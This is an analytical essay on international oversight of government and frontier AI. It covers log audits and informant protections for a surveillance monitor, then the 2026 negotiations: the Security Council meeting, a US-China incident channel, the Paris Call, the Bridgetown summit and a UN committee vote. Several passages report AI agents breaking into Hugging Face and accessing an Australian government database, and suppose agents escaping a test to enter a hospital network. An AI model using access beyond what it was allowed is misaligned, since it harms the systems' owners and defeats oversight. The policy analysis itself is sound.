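The monitor would use procurement records to identify which systems exist. OHCHR recommends public registers of AI tools that could seriously affect human rights, and purchasing rules that require the tools to be auditable. The monitor would need the contracts, including secret ones, to see a system's purpose, supplier and any usage restrictions. Even an agency that uses a free open-weight model has to pay for servers, and often for a contractor to connect the model to its databases, so the monitor should examine those purchases too.

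System logs would show how officials use a tool. For each search, the log should record who ran it, what they asked for, which warrant or other authority they relied on, how many people the system examined and what happened to those it flagged. Inspectors would not have to read everything. They could choose searches at random and check whether each had proper authorisation. If a fraction *p* of all searches lacked it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be:

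chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of searches were unauthorised, inspectors who checked a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. At 1%, the chance would fall to 63%, and they would need to check about 300 searches to raise it to 95%. This method can detect routine abuse with little effort, but it could easily miss a single search for a minister's rival. It also fails if officials can delete log entries or run a second system without logs. A copy of the logs that the agency cannot alter would help inspectors detect deletions, and electricity records might reveal unlogged activity, as they might under a compute treaty.

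The logs would contain private information about the people the agency had searched for, so the monitor could also threaten their privacy. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the logs at the agency, with names hidden unless needed, and taking away only their findings.

A monitor is most likely to learn of an agency's undeclared surveillance system from informants. Unit 8200's archive became publicly known because insiders talked to journalists. OHCHR's 2021 recommendations on AI cover procurement and audits but not whistleblowers. An analyst who reveals a secret programme may go to prison, so informants would need a legal right to give classified information to the monitor, immunity from prosecution for doing so and protection against dismissal. They would also need a reporting channel outside the agency's control, since its managers might otherwise identify them.

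The UN already has an inspectorate with similar rights in another field. An optional protocol to the Convention against Torture lets UN experts visit any place of detention in a member state and interview prisoners in private, and it bars the state from punishing anyone for talking to them. When Ukraine's security service denied them access to some sites in 2016, the experts suspended their visit and said so publicly. They were able to resume it less than four months later. About half the world's countries have joined the protocol, but China, Israel and the United States have not.

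## The 2026 negotiations over independent oversight

An international overseer of AI would depend on governments' consent, much as the UN's torture inspectors can enter only countries that have joined their protocol. At a series of meetings between September and November 2026, governments gave some idea of what they would accept. Many supported common tests for AI models and reporting of serious incidents. The United States rejected a global regulator, and none of the main proposals would have let outsiders examine a government's own use of AI.

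### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In his speech on 22 September, President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. He claimed the United States led China "by a lot" and promised to keep that lead, but said the Justice Department would watch AI closely.

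France held the Security Council's presidency that month and called a meeting on the most advanced models for the following day. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but had never focused specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the Council should deal with AI because it gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as chemistry or hacking. The argument matters legally because the Council can order sanctions only after it finds a threat to the peace.

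The timing was awkward for OpenAI's Sam Altman, one of the speakers. Two days earlier, the UN's scientific panel had published its brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose co-founder Clément Delangue also spoke. On the day of the speeches, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detail on the speakers' requests. Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate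 frontier models and, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Each of them had something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models and publish the results, so common standards would probably cost them less than they would cost a smaller competitor. Asking for rules may also have helped OpenAI's reputation after the summer's break-ins. Bengio founded LawZero, which develops safe-by-design AI, and his third request would favour that line of research. He also co-chairs a panel that is not allowed to recommend policy, so he was asking for more than the panel can. These interests do not make the requests wrong, and the companies would have to follow the rules too.

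The requests covered dangerous models but not governments' misuse of ordinary ones. Amodei spoke two days before the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, a dispute partly about domestic surveillance. Yet the two main risks he described to the Council were misuse, such as for biological weapons, and loss of control. Bengio came closer to the subject by listing concentration of power among three major threats.

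#### What the governments wanted

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated Trump's rejection. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he told the Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that each country's own representatives should legislate for its people, and that countries could cooperate by sharing best practices. He cited US work with AI companies on testing new models and US clearing houses for fixing security flaws as evidence that the United States was acting.

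The democratic argument for this position is that a global regulator would answer partly to unelected governments. The position also suits the United States, which would have the most to open to inspectors. But Australians cannot vote for the American legislators who might have stopped an American company's agent from entering an Australian database.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead and called for open-source development. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models and have trouble buying American chips, so they would benefit from wider use of open models and looser export controls. Fu also said technology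 companies should accept regulation by law and "oversight by the public". He did not extend this to police forces, which Chinese citizens would face serious risks in trying to oversee.

Britain and France were more sympathetic to international rules. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international regulatory framework. Both countries would gain influence from such a framework. Britain has a well-regarded AI Security Institute whose testing methods others might adopt, and France has Mistral AI, a developer that wants customers to have alternatives to American models.

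### The US-China incident channel

Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the Council meeting. Their governments had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Trump had asked the world that week to say "superintelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

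The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal, and its narrowness is probably why the two governments could reach it. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US military, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Such a warning would benefit both governments, and neither would have to admit inspectors to provide one.

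Governments have made similar arrangements quickly before. The Soviet Union did not promptly warn other countries about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, and they learned of it after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges its parties to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. But an AI incident leaves no fallout for a neighbouring country to measure, so a government could more easily conceal it.

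Warnings would also need to be fast. Microsoft's Frederick Humphries told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If officials had to agree on a statement first, a warning could easily take longer.

The channel gives other countries no right to a warning. It is also unsuited to the misuse described in earlier sections, because a ministry that profiles its critics is using its model as intended and would have no incident to report. To raise such misuse, a government would have to complain about practices it might want to keep for itself.

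### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The version Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

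The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers to report "systemic risks" without retaliation.

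The wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already complies. The promise to shut models down covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power.

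US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even the signatories may not want a common monitor. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

The declaration emphasizes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and does not mention surveillance. Its whistleblower clause could be the most useful one for exposing state misuse, since insiders revealed Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls. But an intelligence officer would be unwise to rely on the clause, because the declaration has no legal force and "systemic risks" does not obviously include spying on a population.

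### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the organisers did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules. At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year.

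The proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and help for countries that cannot apply them alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). "Independent oversight" could mean an inspectorate or evaluators in each country who do not work for the companies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said the framework should help each country develop its own mechanisms. National mechanisms are much easier for governments to accept than foreign inspectors, but an evaluator who reports to an interior ministry is unlikely to expose misuse by that ministry.

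A year is enough time to agree on principles if governments want to. The second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the Assembly session that opens that September both fall within it. Creating an agency would take much longer, since nearly four years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA and its founding. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres repeated his request to the Security Council on 24 November and said that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. He has an institutional interest, because he argues that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead.

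Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more concerned with the position of small customers. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. The switch would protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but it would not help if another government cut Barbados off, as the US government did to all foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June. Summit participants also suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies fund regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power, which could do more to address that problem.

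The gap in expertise is also large. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to technological incidents and low-income countries have six. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety". But Smith, whose company sells the cloud services that poorer countries would use, also said AI needed to spread more quickly in those countries.

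The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose less from a slowdown if their competitors also had to slow down, which may be one reason they prefer international rules to acting alone.

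### The vote on Russia's draft

While Guterres was addressing the Security Council, governments were dividing over a much milder text in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Russia had submitted a 13-point draft supporting the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the committee voted on it on 24 November. The draft was approved by 79 votes to 57.

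Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian reports, such as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42, while EconoTimes gives 47 and cites a UN press release. Turnout slightly favours 47, which would mean 183 countries took part, in line with the 183 and 184 that took part in votes on two other drafts in the same press release. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for one of those other drafts, so the figure may be a copying error. The difference doesn't affect the result, because the UN excludes abstentions when calculating a majority. Countries that voted yes made up 58% of the 136 that took a side, but only 41% of the UN's members.

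Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the resolution stresses the importance of keeping AI from becoming the monopoly of a few companies and states, and calls for developing countries to have wider access to it. The resolution also says that everyone should respect and protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft excludes military uses, which suits Russia, since its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI.

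Most of the draft would be hard to oppose if it came from another sponsor. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating the technology and setting its rules. Their complaint is reasonable, but the draft would not require anyone to share chips or models. North Korea's sponsorship also shows that a government can support a human rights clause at the UN without intending to apply it at home.

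The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It also had an obvious interest in defeating a text against monopoly, because American companies and export controls were likely targets. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before the real discussions had begun. EU countries had supported the scientific panel in February, so they had not turned against it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

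Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. Mexico's position suggests that they were more than that, since it voted for the draft but asked other countries to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue, a problem the draft did not solve.

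The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but its approval would produce only a recommendation. The division over the draft matters more than its text. In 2024 the Assembly adopted both an American and a Chinese resolution on civilian AI without a vote, but two years later it could not agree on a text supporting bodies it had created by consensus.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

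China has also promoted a venue outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Chinese officials describe it as a complement to the UN and a way to share technology, train people and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries.

This would appeal to a country that worries about American export controls, though China has shown with rare earths that it will restrict exports too.

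An organisation led by China would be ill-suited to monitoring surveillance, because Beijing would have little reason to question how foreign customers use the products Chinese companies sell them. It could also compete with the Paris signatories over how to test models. Fu Cong warned the Security Council that rival groups would produce incompatible technical standards, and a separate organisation in Shanghai could add to that problem.

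### Whose consent each route needs

A majority of governments cannot force a country to open its data centres to inspectors. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. In the Security Council, either could veto an order to admit inspectors, though neither can veto a procedural decision such as putting AI on the agenda.

Governments could pursue oversight through a body open to every UN member, an agreement centred on the United States and China, or a coalition of middle powers such as the countries that signed the Paris Call.

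| Route | Who must agree | What could start soon | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN body | A majority to create it, and each state that it inspects | A common definition of incidents, shared evidence, help with testing | Access to American and Chinese data centres without their consent |
| US-China core | Washington and Beijing | Warnings about serious incidents | A say for other countries, and scrutiny of the two governments |
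| Middle-power coalition | Its members, and companies that want their business | Joint testing, published results, conditions on purchases | Developers and data centres beyond its reach |

A UN body has the best claim to represent countries that buy AI but do not build it. The General Assembly could create one despite American opposition, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. The body could then publish common definitions and help countries that lack incident teams. But governments would lose little by refusing inspections, and those most willing to accept them would probably have the least to hide.

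An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the computing power while needing only two signatories, which is why MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. If the two governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other, they could move from issuing warnings to verifying compliance. They would still share an interest in exempting their own intelligence agencies and in deciding who else could buy advanced chips.

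The middle powers can act without either government's permission because companies want to sell to them. Macron argued in his message to Bridgetown that market access should depend on accepting the Paris principles. The EU already has a similar law, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold there to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. A coalition could add purchasing rules that give customers logs, outside audits and notice before a supplier withdraws a model.

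It could also inspect what is on its own territory. Unit 8200's archive was on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, one of the first countries to sign the Paris Call. A Dutch regulator with power to examine a cloud company's high-risk government contracts might have found the project before journalists did. The Israeli unit apparently moved the data within days of the press reports, so the regulator would also have needed power to preserve evidence quickly. The Paris Call creates neither power, and its members would probably exempt their own agencies.

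Market access is also weaker leverage when customers have no good substitute. A developer might withdraw its model from a small market to avoid an audit, and the US government might retaliate against rules aimed mainly at American companies. A coalition that included the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan would be harder to abandon, but it would still have no leverage over a Chinese police force that runs DeepSeek on its own machines, or over the Pentagon's use of an American model.

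Many developing countries may distrust such a coalition. Sierra Leone was the only African country among the first nine signatories of the Paris Call. Canada, Japan and Norway, which also signed, voted against Russia's draft two weeks later, so governments that supported the draft could easily conclude that rich countries want oversight only on their own terms. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 leaders had signed by then. Offering new members a share of the regional chip pools and a vote on the testing rules would give them a better reason to join than threatening their market access.

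The three routes can proceed at the same time, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests that they might eventually join up through the UN's processes. Agreeing on the common definition of an incident that Bengio requested would be a good first step, because it could be used in a warning from Beijing, a report to a European regulator and a UN database. Britain will have a chance to promote such a definition at the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block it.
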